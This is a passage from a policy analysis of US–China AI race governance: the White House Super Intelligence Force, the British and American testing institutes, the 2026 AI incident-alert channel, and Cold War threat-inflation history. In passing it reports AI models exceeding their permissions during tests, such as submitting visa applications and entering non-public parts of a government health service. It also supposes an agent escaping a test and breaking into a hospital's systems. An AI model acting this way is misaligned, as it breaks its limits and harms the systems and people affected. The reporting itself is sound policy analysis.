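The members discussed no new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The force's first action, a few days before the meeting, was also domestic. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports, citing a State Department spokesman, that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during a test. The force's leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late reports of such incidents. To encourage reporting,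 they have since urged agencies to limit the liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*.

A good reporting system for American companies could also help manage the AI race. The United States and China agreed in September to warn each other about AI incidents, but if a company hides an accident from the American government, the government can't warn China about it.

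Otherwise, the force's leaders have described its purpose almost entirely in terms of competition. Trump said it would ensure that America continues to lead the world in AI. Kupor told Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, that "we need to win". A group with those instructions has little reason to ask whether both countries would prefer a slower race. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that in October Vinh Nguyen, an expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, included dialogue with China among the priorities the force should adopt. The tasks that members assigned at the first meeting did not include such dialogue.

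The risk study, which the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology will write, might still matter to the question of restraint. It will cover cyberattacks and infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and the control of AI models. These risks make up much of *c*, the shared cost of accidents, misuse and loss of control in the RAND model. If the council found that *c* was larger than officials had assumed, that would strengthen the case that the United States and China are in an assurance game, although nobody asked the council to consider China's choices.

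Who leads the study may affect how readers take it. Curi places Sacks and Michael among the officials wary of slowing AI development, while Bessent and Wiles have quietly encouraged some oversight. A finding from Sacks that the risks were serious would therefore be hard to dismiss as alarmism, while a reassuring one would need more checking.

### The British and American testing institutes

The main civilian bodies test AI models. Britain set up a Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023 with £100 million and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and gave it a stronger focus on crime and national security. By then it was one of the largest bodies of its kind, with about £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff.

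The institute tests whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems, and whether they could escape human control. It also studies safeguards and how to get around them. This work helps estimate the danger of using an AI model, which several mathematical models of races depend on. But the institute does not assess what foreign governments want, and research on races between states is not one of its main programmes.

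It has contributed to one publication that touches on the subject. Its staff provide the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report*, a research review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The first full edition, in January 2025, discussed how competition can push companies and governments to give safety less priority. The report's advisory panel included experts nominated by the American and Chinese governments. However, the report summarises existing research and does not recommend policies, so it describes the dangers of a race without advising ministers on what to offer a rival.

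The American institute has changed more than the British one. The Commerce Department founded it as the US AI Safety Institute after the Bletchley summit in November 2023, and Congress allowed it up to $10 million in its first year. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to assess American and foreign AI systems, evaluate the state of international competition, and guard American companies against burdensome foreign regulation.

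This gives the centre a mandate to study only who is ahead in the race. In September 2025 it tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek against American ones on 19 benchmarks and found them behind on performance, cost and security. The comparison helps estimate the size of a lead, which in the model by Armstrong and colleagues affects how much safety the leader can maintain without being overtaken. It does not show whether China would slow down if the United States did.

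By November 2026 the centre had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials had also asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. The Commerce Department runs voluntary reviews of new models, and has already reviewed leading ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The concern is reasonable, because a tester who answered to the White House might feel pressure to play down a model's dangers if the White House wanted it released quickly. But a closer link could also bring test results to the president sooner.

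### The network of institutes

Nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members include Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore and Kenya. They have run joint tests to check whether they get the same results from the same model, including in different languages. In late 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety" as Britain and the United States had already done with their own institutes.

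Agreed testing methods would be useful in any treaty, because inspectors and developers have to interpret results in the same way. But like the NATO centres, the network is limited because China is not a member. Chinese officials might see methods agreed among allies as another American standard, and some of the work would have to be redone with Chinese specialists.

### China's counterpart

China's closest counterpart to Britain's government institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese experts presented in Paris in February 2025. It is a network of existing institutions rather than a single government institute, and its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and a government research academy for telecommunications. The association represents Chinese work on AI safety abroad and can advise the government, while its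 members do most of the testing.

The association therefore has better contact with rivals than the British and American institutes, although it says little publicly about what Chinese leaders would accept. Foreign experts who talk to its members can't be sure how far they speak for the government. Some members do advise the government, so the conversations are worth having, but a foreign government would be unwise to treat members' views as official offers.

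Other Chinese bodies set technical standards. A national committee on cybersecurity standards published an AI safety framework in 2024, and a second version a year later gave more attention to the danger of losing control of AI. Both versions focus more on hazards within China's industry than on competition with the United States.

China's foreign ministry has addressed the race more directly. In a 2021 paper on military AI, it urged countries, especially major powers, not to seek absolute military advantage. China gave up nothing by calling for restraint, and a country that thinks it is behind has an obvious reason to do so. Chinese officials may also have studied the race more frankly in private. An outsider who compared only published mandates would miss any such studies, just as a Chinese analyst would miss classified American work.

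### The United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly summary of the evidence on AI's opportunities and risks. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The members nevertheless include American and Chinese researchers.

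Unlike the steering committee and the Super Intelligence Force, the panel has people from the two leading countries reading the same evidence. But its members are not allowed to study military uses of AI, and their reports must not prescribe policies. They could therefore describe how commercial competition weakens safety work, but not examine an AI arms race or recommend a way out of it.

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research, a much older UN body, comes closer to the full remit. It published Caughley's study of nuclear arms races and has also studied confidence-building measures for military AI. Its researchers regularly meet diplomats from rival states. But the institute serves the UN's whole membership and relies mostly on voluntary contributions. It has no access to any country's secret intelligence, and it could not privately tell an American or Chinese leader that their policy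 was based on the wrong game-theoretic model.

### How the bodies compare

The table is based on the legal text for the steering committee, the White House's reported account of the Super Intelligence Force, and the other bodies' public mandates and main publications. "No" means that such work does not appear in these documents, though it may exist in secret.

| Body | Capabilities | Rivals' intentions | Coordination failure | Coordination mechanisms | Contact with rivals |
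|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon steering committee | Yes | Partly: doctrine and pursuit of AGI | No | No | No |
| Super Intelligence Force | Partly: risks and incidents | No | No | Only with and among American companies | No |
| CAISSI (United States) | Yes, including foreign models | No | No | Only testing methods | No |
| AI Security Institute (Britain) | Yes | No | Briefly, through the *International AI Safety Report* | Only testing methods | Some, through the same report |
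| International network | Yes | No | No | Only testing methods | No, since China is not a member |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Partly, through its members | No | No | Partly: exchanges on safety | Yes |
| UN scientific panel | Yes, for civilian AI | No | Possibly, for civilian AI | No | Yes |
| UN Institute for Disarmament Research | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The column on rivals' intentions is the weakest. Only the steering committee has a clear duty to study them, and it has to assess only where adversaries are heading. A rival's direction is poor evidence of what it would prefer if it trusted the other side. Suppose analysts think there is a 60 percent chance that a rival would hold back if it were sure the other side would too. They then see it build a huge data centre. If a rival that wanted restraint but felt threatened would build one 90 percent of the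 time, and a rival determined to win would build one 95 percent of the time, the analysts should lower their estimate only from 60 to 59 percent.

Contact with the rival can reveal much more than additional satellite pictures. If the first kind of rival would accept a private offer of joint limits 70 percent of the time, and the second kind 30 percent, an acceptance should raise the estimated probability that the rival is the first kind from 60 to 78 percent. An office that studies capabilities but never talks to the rival, or to anyone who does, will therefore find it hard to work out which kind it faces.

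### Neglect or a sensible division of labour?

The table could mean that governments have neglected coordination. The US government alone has a committee of senior defence officials, a presidential task force and a testing centre working on AI, but none of them has a public duty to study how the two powers could both slow down. Such neglect could do great harm, because a state that mistakes an assurance game for a prisoner's dilemma races needlessly, and technical testing would not reveal the mistake.

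The other reading is that coordination is a job for other institutions. Diplomats negotiate, and intelligence services estimate what foreign leaders want. In the United States, the Secretary of State also inherited ACDA's authority to pay for research on arms control. Research institutes can study restraint more freely than officials, because an official who published a paper on what the United States might concede could weaken the country's position in the next talks. RAND worked out a condition for telling the two games apart, and Chinese and Western researchers have written together about verification.

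The second reading seems right for the testing institutes. Companies show them unreleased models because they are technical bodies, and might show them less if their findings were used in negotiations with China. Their experts, such as chemists who test models for weapons risks, also have no special knowledge of Chinese politics and should probably keep to testing.

The argument is less convincing for the government as a whole. Leaving disarmament to diplomats in the 1950s worked badly enough that Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The State Department has the authority to pay for such research, but that authority does not provide the staff to do it. Outside institutes can fill some of the gap, but their researchers cannot see secret intelligence, and ministers do not have to read their work. The main unknown is how much the intelligence services already do. They may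 have good estimates of how Chinese leaders would respond to an American slowdown, which would make the problem smaller than the public record suggests.

The argument for leaving restraint to others is weakest for the steering committee and the Super Intelligence Force, because both will advise on how fast the United States should move, and that advice depends on how China would respond. Clayton could get an estimate of China's response fairly easily, since the agencies that would write it already answer to the director of national intelligence.

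## What do the US–China talks on AI show?

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in 2024, let them lapse for about two years, and resumed them in 2026. Neither government has announced a permanent expert staff for the talks, so they show how much two rivals can agree on without one. By early December 2026 the two governments had agreed to warn each other about AI incidents, but had not said publicly what would count as an incident.

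### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued separate accounts instead of a joint statement and announced no projects or rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. That November, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

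The newsletter aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, credits the Geneva meeting with producing this statement. That may be right, but the statement was easy to make, since neither country had said it wanted to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. It also left "human control" undefined. If a computer detects an attack and recommends a response, an officer with five minutes to approve it is still formally in control. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, and wants the two countries to agree on red lines and detailed ways to assess the risks.

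The talks then stopped. Geopolitechs reports that the second Trump administration showed little interest in reviving them and concentrated on chip exports. The AI talks resumed after Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May, China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Trump was less definite, telling Fox News that guardrails were hard to agree on "when we are competing with each other". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to begin. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that the first session was part of trade talks in the United States in September.

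On 20 September, in New York, Bessent proposed to the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. Five days later, at the end of a state visit by Xi, the White House announced an agreement. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are almost identical. Both governments promise a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, another exchange in November, and a communication channel for incidents. The main difference is that the Chinese text uses "AI", while the White House calls the forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use that term.

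### Did the November round take place?

There is no public record that the planned US–China dialogue on AI took place, and neither government has published a result. On 10 November, Bessent said that the United States had begun a new round of dialogue with China, according to Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026). A week later, the governments had still not announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, in a meeting of about an hour that also covered trade and Taiwan. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety but mentions neither the dialogue nor the channel.

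Officials may have met privately, and either government could describe the Shenzhen conversation as the promised exchange. But the two presidents had an hour and a long agenda, so they were unlikely to work out reporting rules.

AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes an interview in which Bessent gave two versions of the presidents' Shenzhen promise on military AI. In the first, humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the second, no "major military operation" should begin without a human. Many warships carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, and using them that way would break the first version but not the second. Xi's public statement that AI should always remain under human control doesn't settle which version China accepted. A specialist reviewing a draft would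 probably have noticed the ambiguity, although the leaders may have preferred to leave it in.

### The mismatch in Geneva

*Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary (Singer, 2026), explains why the 2024 meeting achieved so little. The United States sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks from AI, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls on advanced AI chips.

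Geopolitechs describes the delegations slightly differently. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, which included senior officials who worked on AI safety. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, rather than a technical agency, led the Chinese side, but the science ministry, the internet regulator and two other agencies also took part. Chinese officials seem to have treated the meeting mainly as a way to steady relations with the United States, much as they had used talks on climate change.

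The two governments could have discovered this difference in advance by exchanging lists of delegates and ranking the topics they wanted to discuss. Once American officials saw that a diplomatic department was leading China's delegation, they could have asked for a separate session between the technical agencies. They could also have offered to discuss chips at another meeting, to keep China's objections from taking time away from the discussion of risks. It is not public how much of this either side tried.

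Preparation could not have changed what the two governments wanted. China wanted chips, and the United States would not trade them for promises about safety, which Singer thinks it should still refuse to do. Experts also could not have stopped a new American president from losing interest eight months later. But they could have told both governments early on that the disagreement over chips would block any larger deal, which might have saved some effort.

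The 2026 talks provide a partial test. The United States kept export controls out of the September discussions, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), and China accepted the alert system within five days. Separating the subjects may have helped, but other things had changed too. Singer points out that the Shanghai AI Laboratory had developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that an Anthropic co-founder called the results similar to his company's. Anthropic's Claude Mythos had also found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, which worried officials in both countries. An alert system is also a much smaller commitment than the limits on AI that a trade for chips might have involved.

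The talks may now have a different mismatch, between the officials in charge and the subject. A finance minister and a vice-premier who handles economic affairs oversee them. China's foreign ministry led in Geneva but apparently no longer does. A journalist asked the ministry in October when the dialogue would meet, and a spokesperson suggested asking the department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. Senior economic officials can get a president's attention, but they will need specialists to tell them when an AI model has escaped human control.

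### What an incident channel needs

According to a summary by aisafetychina, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warns that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test at an American company and breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers. Chinese officials can see the intrusion but not whether it was deliberate.

A warning could prevent this if the rules are clear. Suppose Chinese officials initially see a 30 percent chance that the intrusion is deliberate. They expect the United States to report 80 percent of real accidents promptly, and to falsely report 20 percent of attacks as accidents. A report should then lower their estimate to 10 percent, while silence should raise it to 63 percent. If the rules are vague and American officials report only 30 percent of accidents, a report lowers the estimate only to 22 percent,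 and silence raises it only to 33 percent.

The vague channel is almost useless. Clear rules make a channel much more informative, but they also make a missed report more alarming. A government that agrees to such rules therefore needs people who can reliably follow them.

The table lists what such a channel needs and what the two governments have made public.

| Requirement | Purpose | Public status in early December 2026 |
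|---|---|---|
| Agreed definition of an incident | Both sides know when to expect a report | None published |
| Named contacts | A warning reaches someone who can act on it at any hour | None named |
| Message format | Staff can write and translate a report quickly | None published |
| Technical staff | Someone can judge how serious a report is | None announced for the channel |
| Exercises | Both sides find mistakes before a real incident | None announced |

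The governments may have settled some of these points privately. The Cold War hotline and the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers offer models for contacts and formats. They help less with defining an AI incident, because AI incidents vary a great deal and are harder to define than a missile launch.

A recent accident shows the difficulty of deciding which incidents should require a warning to the other government. EconoTimes reports that an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics during an internal exercise in June 2026. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed any patient's records. If the service had been Chinese, a rule based on loss of control would have required a warning, but a rule based on harm probably would not have. The loss-of-control rule seems better for a warning system, because an agent that does no harm in one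 network may still be active in another. But it would produce more reports, and each would reveal that an American company had lost control of a model.

China seems to want detailed rules. Before the November date, Yuyuan Tantian, an account run by Chinese state television, published *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It said the talks should settle which events each side must report, how soon, what information it must share, and what happens if it fails to report. It also proposed a common scale for grading risks. The rule on failing to report may be the hardest, since a government would have to accept a penalty for not reporting an accident that it might not have known about.

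The first message could be short. It might give the time, the affected systems, whether the developer has regained control, and how to recognise the model's activity on a network. It would not have to explain how the model works or how it escaped. Technical staff receiving it would still need to ask questions, because a report that an agent "exceeded its permissions" could describe a harmless bug or an agent copying itself to other computers.

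Xiao recommends joint or parallel exercises. In a parallel exercise, each country could work through the same fictional incident at home, and the two could later compare the messages they would have sent. Each would reveal less about its internal procedures than in a joint exercise. A parallel exercise would also provide some regular contact between the two governments. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the governments need such contact before a crisis.

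### What each side wants from the talks

Bessent has mainly presented the talks as a way to manage risk. In May he said they would help keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. By November he was also stressing the need to prevent misunderstandings between the two governments. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that the two governments also plan to exchange methods for testing advanced models. None of this involves slowing AI development, and Bessent still wants American companies to keep their lead.

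China has described a broader purpose for the dialogue. In September a foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said it would help AI benefit people widely and contribute to a stable relationship with the United States, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). Guo also said that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI. Trump, by contrast, said in Shenzhen that he opposed global rules that could stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). When a reporter at Guo's press conference asked whether China was changing its position by accepting a narrow arrangement that seemed to follow American thinking, Guo did not answer directly, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026).

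These aims still allow the two countries to warn each other about accidents, but they could make a larger agreement difficult. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University says that China would not accept "being folded passively into" frameworks that the United States defines alone. A technically sound American proposal might fail if Chinese experts had no part in writing it.

### The case against talking

Some critics fear that a rival will use such talks to buy time. This could happen if the leading country slowed down while it negotiated, but neither country has slowed down so far. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that the dialogue and the channel would not restrain either country's research or change the balance of power between them. Neither includes verification or enforcement. The US Commerce Department even tightened China's access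 to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Chinese sceptics could equally say that the talks help the United States look cooperative while it extends its lead. The fear of delay would be more serious if either government offered to pause its work for as long as the talks continued.

The risk of leaking an advantage is more immediate. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes former American officials who argue that the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. But China could learn about American weaknesses in the same way. American accusations of AI theft add to the mistrust, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026).

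Singer would limit what the two sides share. They could compare ways of organising "red teams", which try to make a model misbehave, but should not reveal the prompts they use to extract sensitive data from models or specialised knowledge in areas such as biology. Singer wants AI companies to advise the government on what might give away trade secrets, while officials bear in mind that the companies have interests of their own.

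These limits seem workable for incident alerts, which need few technical details, but they are harder to apply to testing. A good test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon may itself contain dangerous knowledge, so the two sides might be unable to share their most useful tests.

### Who prepares the talks now?

Universities and think tanks do much of the visible preparation. In 2019, the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, where Xiao and Sun work, began a "track two" dialogue (unofficial meetings between experts) on AI and national security. Its participants have worked on a shared glossary, which official negotiators could use when they define an incident.

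Agreement between experts does not guarantee agreement between governments. In March 2024, leading Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and endorsed several red lines, including that no AI should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval. Two months later, the US and Chinese governments met in Geneva and could not produce a joint statement.

Unofficial work may have had more influence in 2026. Just before the May summit, Xiao proposed technical exchanges on testing, exercises, work on shared terms, and a channel for communicating about incidents. The September agreement included such a channel, and the two governments have since planned to exchange testing methods. Officials could have reached the same ideas independently, since experts in both countries had discussed them for years. According to aisafetychina, views like Xiao's are not official policy but help to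 shape the debate in China. American think tanks have also continued to contribute. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covers an October discussion at Brookings of practical steps for the dialogue.

Experts outside government can keep meeting when official talks stop, but they cannot commit their governments to anything or decide who will answer a warning that arrives at night.

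The best evidence for having a standing staff is that the two sides reached the September agreement before doing the detailed work. People close to the Chinese negotiators told Yuyuan Tantian that time had been very short, so the two sides had left specific issues for November. A few specialists on each side could have drafted a definition and a message format in the four months between the May summit and the September agreement. The Cold War hotline opened ten weeks after Washington and Moscow signed the hotline agreement, but they had settled the cable route and equipment before signing. Ten weeks after the September announcement, neither Washington nor Beijing has said that the AI channel is working.

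A lack of political interest could also explain the delay, in which case more drafts would not help. But a draft would make it easier to tell, because if the presidents had a workable text and did not adopt it, the obstacle would be political. They are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, which leaves their officials little time to write a draft.

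## Can studying a race make it worse?

A body of experts might prolong the race it was set up to manage. A government pays the analysts to watch a rival, so they look for threats, and their estimates help justify more spending. The rival sees the spending and builds more weapons, which seems to prove the analysts right. Critics call the initial overstatement of the rival's capability or intent "threat inflation".

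Even honest analysts can raise the alarm too often. Suppose missing a real threat would damage an analyst's career nine times as much as raising a false alarm. The analyst then best protects their career by raising the alarm whenever the chance of a real threat exceeds 10 percent. But if a missed threat would harm the country only twice as much as a false alarm, the threshold should be about 33 percent.

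The rival's response can also hide part of the mistake. Suppose a rival plans to build 100 missiles, but analysts expect 300. The analysts' government builds 160 more than it otherwise would, and the rival responds by building 80 more than it had planned, for a total of 180. The forecast was 200 too high when it was made, but it now looks only 120 too high because the government acted on it.

### The missile gap

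In August 1958, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 a year or two later. These figures described what Soviet factories could produce if ordered to, but many politicians and journalists treated them as a forecast. Khrushchev's boasts made the numbers more believable.

The estimates also tended to suit the budgets of the people who made them. The Soviet Union had 4 intercontinental missiles in mid-1961. In August 1960, the US Air Force, which would build most of the missiles needed in response, had expected it to have 200 by then. The CIA had expected 150, and the Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, had expected 50.

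The Air Force and its suppliers gained from the alarm, and so did John F. Kennedy, who campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. President Eisenhower had spy-plane photographs that cast doubt on the gap, but would not reveal them.

It is less clear that the estimates caused the American build-up. By September 1961, satellite photographs had brought the official estimate of Soviet missiles down to between 10 and 25, yet the build-up continued. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, said in 1967 that this was because officials had been unsure how many missiles the Soviet Union would build later, and that with better information the United States would have needed a smaller arsenal.

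There is some evidence that the Soviet Union responded. In October 1961 the Pentagon announced that the United States was far ahead. The next year Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, partly to make up for his shortage of long-range ones. By 1970 the Soviet Union had more land-based long-range missiles than the United States. But the American number had stopped growing in 1967, and the Soviet number kept rising. Harold Brown, a later Secretary of Defense, described the pattern as "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build". Reaction to the United States was probably only one of several Soviet motives.

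### Team B

After the missile gap, American analysts made the opposite mistake. For much of the 1960s they underestimated how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union would deploy, as the strategist Albert Wohlstetter showed in 1974. Critics concluded that the CIA had become complacent. In 1976 its director, George H. W. Bush, let three panels of outsiders examine the same secret evidence as the agency's analysts. The best known, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet aims and is the panel people usually mean by "Team B".

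Pipes's panel argued that the CIA had wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. It believed that these leaders did not accept that nuclear war would be mutual suicide and were seeking the ability to fight and win one. The panel also suggested that the Soviet Union might have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, about twice the number it actually had.

The panel's reasoning about submarines was worse. It found no evidence that the Soviet Union had deployed a way of detecting American submarines without listening for them, and suggested that the lack of evidence might mean such a system existed but had escaped notice. Suppose there was a 20 percent chance that the system existed, and a 90 percent chance that American intelligence would miss it if it did. Finding nothing should then have lowered the estimate to about 18 percent.

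Later evidence went against the panel on the most important points. In 1983 the CIA reported that Soviet spending on new weapons had hardly grown since 1976, the year the panel warned of a relentless build-up. After the Cold War, the contractor BDM interviewed former Soviet officials and officers for the Pentagon. Its 1995 study concluded that American analysts had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated how strongly nuclear weapons deterred Soviet leaders. The panel had a point about military planning, since Soviet generals had prepared in detail to fight a nuclear war, but those plans are poor evidence that Soviet political leaders wanted one.

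Someone leaked the panel's conclusions within weeks, and opponents of arms control used them for years. The conclusions probably helped build support for the military spending of the early 1980s, although the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 must have mattered too.

### The Office of Net Assessment

The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which spent half a century comparing American forces with those of rivals, is the obvious test of the objection. Andrew Krepinevich's *The Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust* traces the office to a 1973 agreement between Henry Kissinger and the Secretary of Defense, James Schlesinger. Its first director, Andrew Marshall, a former RAND analyst, stayed until 2015, when he was 93. The office had about a dozen staff and cost $10 million to $20 million a year, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hegseth closes Pentagon office focused on future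 wars* (2025). That is at most about $1 in every $42,000 of the Pentagon's budget.

An assessment was supposed to compare the two sides and point out opportunities for the United States. According to *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (2025), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, the staff looked 10 to 50 years ahead and drew on history, economics and the study of cultures as well as military data. They also paid outsiders for research and ran war games. Marshall wanted a diagnosis rather than a list of recommendations. The staff sent their findings directly to the Pentagon's leaders so that other offices could not weaken them.

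Krepinevich's main example of the office's influence concerns the Soviet economy. In the early 1970s, the CIA thought that the Soviet Union spent about 6 percent of its output on its military, the same share as the United States. But the Soviet economy was only half as large, and Soviet forces were bigger. The Soviet Union would have had to spend 12 percent just to match American spending, so either its planners were remarkably efficient or the estimate was too low. Marshall's office argued that the estimate was too low, and the CIA eventually raised it to between 16 and 18 percent. Krepinevich took this to mean that time favoured the United States.

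This is nearly the reverse of threat inflation, because it made the rival look weaker in the long run. But a higher share of spending can also suggest determination, and American hardliners read it that way. The political scientist Michael Desch disputes how much credit Marshall deserves. In *Don't Worship at the Altar of Andrew Marshall* (The National Interest, 2014), he argues that the CIA was less wrong than Marshall's admirers say, and that Marshall often thought the Soviet Union was using its resources better than the United States was.

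The office also studied how the Soviet Union would react to American weapons. President Carter cancelled the B-1 bomber in 1977 because the United States already had missiles that could reach Soviet targets. Marshall's staff pointed out that Soviet leaders were obsessed with air attack and had more than 37,000 miles of border to defend. If the United States kept building bombers, the Soviet Union would keep spending heavily on air defences. President Reagan revived the B-1 in 1981, partly because of this analysis. According to Krepinevich, American analysts later calculated that the Soviet Union had spent about ten times as much on air defence as the United States had spent on bombers.

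In the B-1 case, the purpose of the policy was to make the Soviet Union spend more on air defences. That might have been clever, since air defences do not threaten cities and the money could have gone into missiles, but the reasoning leaves out the danger of a nervous opponent. In 1983 the Soviet air defence force shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed over Soviet territory, killing 269 people. The B-1 was not yet in service and did not cause this, but it was supposed to increase the same fear of intruding aircraft.

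The office's work on China comes closer to matching every step in the objection. The office promoted a plan called Air-Sea Battle, in which stealthy bombers and submarines would destroy China's long-range radars before a larger naval attack. The Air Force and Navy listed more than 200 initiatives that they said the plan required, including new weapons. *Planning the next war*, an article about the office, says the list came partly from Marshall's war games. A Washington Post report, excerpted in Small Wars Journal's *Air-Sea Battle and the Office of Net Assessment* (2012), said the plan had angered the Chinese military and some analysts feared such strikes could start a nuclear war. Some Army and Marine Corps officers, whose services would have had less to do, thought the plan was too expensive.

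It is harder to show that Air-Sea Battle made China arm faster. China's build-up began well before the plan, and Krepinevich says that rivalry between the American military services obstructed the plan. The case is evidence that an assessment can justify spending and annoy a rival, but it shows little about what the rival then built.

### The critics and the closure

An old Pentagon joke called Marshall's staff the "Office of Threat Inflation". The Washington Examiner's *Hear No Evil* repeats the joke but says that nobody who knew Marshall's work would call him an alarmist. Both views have some support. Marshall sponsored interviews with Soviet émigrés that revealed ethnic divisions in the Red Army, and by 1987 his office had concluded that the Soviet Union was in decline. But he also contributed to the Team B exercise. Desch adds that in the late 1950s Marshall had access to intelligence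 that should have shown the missile gap was a myth, yet worked for Kennedy's campaign.

Another concern is that the office reportedly gave almost $3 million a year to the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a think tank that Krepinevich used to run. This was about 40 percent of the center's budget. Krepinevich had also worked for Marshall, so his praise needs outside evidence to support it. Such evidence is hard to find because by 2014 the Pentagon had declassified only one of roughly 25 assessments.

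Secrecy also made it hard to tell whether the office was doing its job. In a letter to Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, Senator Chuck Grassley (2025) complained that, as of June 2020, the office had not completed a net assessment since 2007. The office had also classified its whole list of contracts. The work it paid for included a workshop report on whether Americans are a "warlike people" and a study of Vladimir Putin's movements and brain development. Others criticised the office for neglecting the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

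In 1997 and 2013, two earlier Secretaries of Defense considered moving or closing the Office of Net Assessment, but its admirers persuaded them not to. Hegseth closed it on 13 March 2025. According to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists*, his memo reassigned the staff, ended the contracts and asked for a plan within 30 days to rebuild the office around his own priorities. RSIS thinks politics played a part, since a Pentagon social media account accused the office of involvement in the "Russian collusion hoax". Threat inflation does not seem to have been a reason for the closure.

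The Washington Post reported in October 2025 that Hegseth had restored the office in a downgraded form with a smaller budget. Its present size is unclear. The Pentagon had asked for about $3.5 million for one of the office's research programmes in fiscal 2026, according to HigherGov's *ODNA Technology and Resource Analysis*. In August 2026, the Department of Defense (2026) still listed the directorship as disestablished in its official list of posts.

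### Competing well and avoiding a bad outcome

The Office of Net Assessment asked how the United States could compete well, which is a different question from how both sides could avoid an outcome neither wants. If a rival wastes money on air defences, a competitor counts the waste as a gain. An analyst looking for mutual restraint would count it as a cost to one side and ask whether it had made the rival more afraid, and so less likely to hold back.

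Marshall's starting assumption made the question of restraint difficult to raise. In a 1972 report for RAND, quoted by Desch, he described the arms competition with the Soviet Union as "for planning purposes, endless". This was sensible for a military planner, who has to be ready if talks fail. But someone who assumes that a race cannot end has little reason to study what might end it. (The first strategic arms agreements were signed that same year.)

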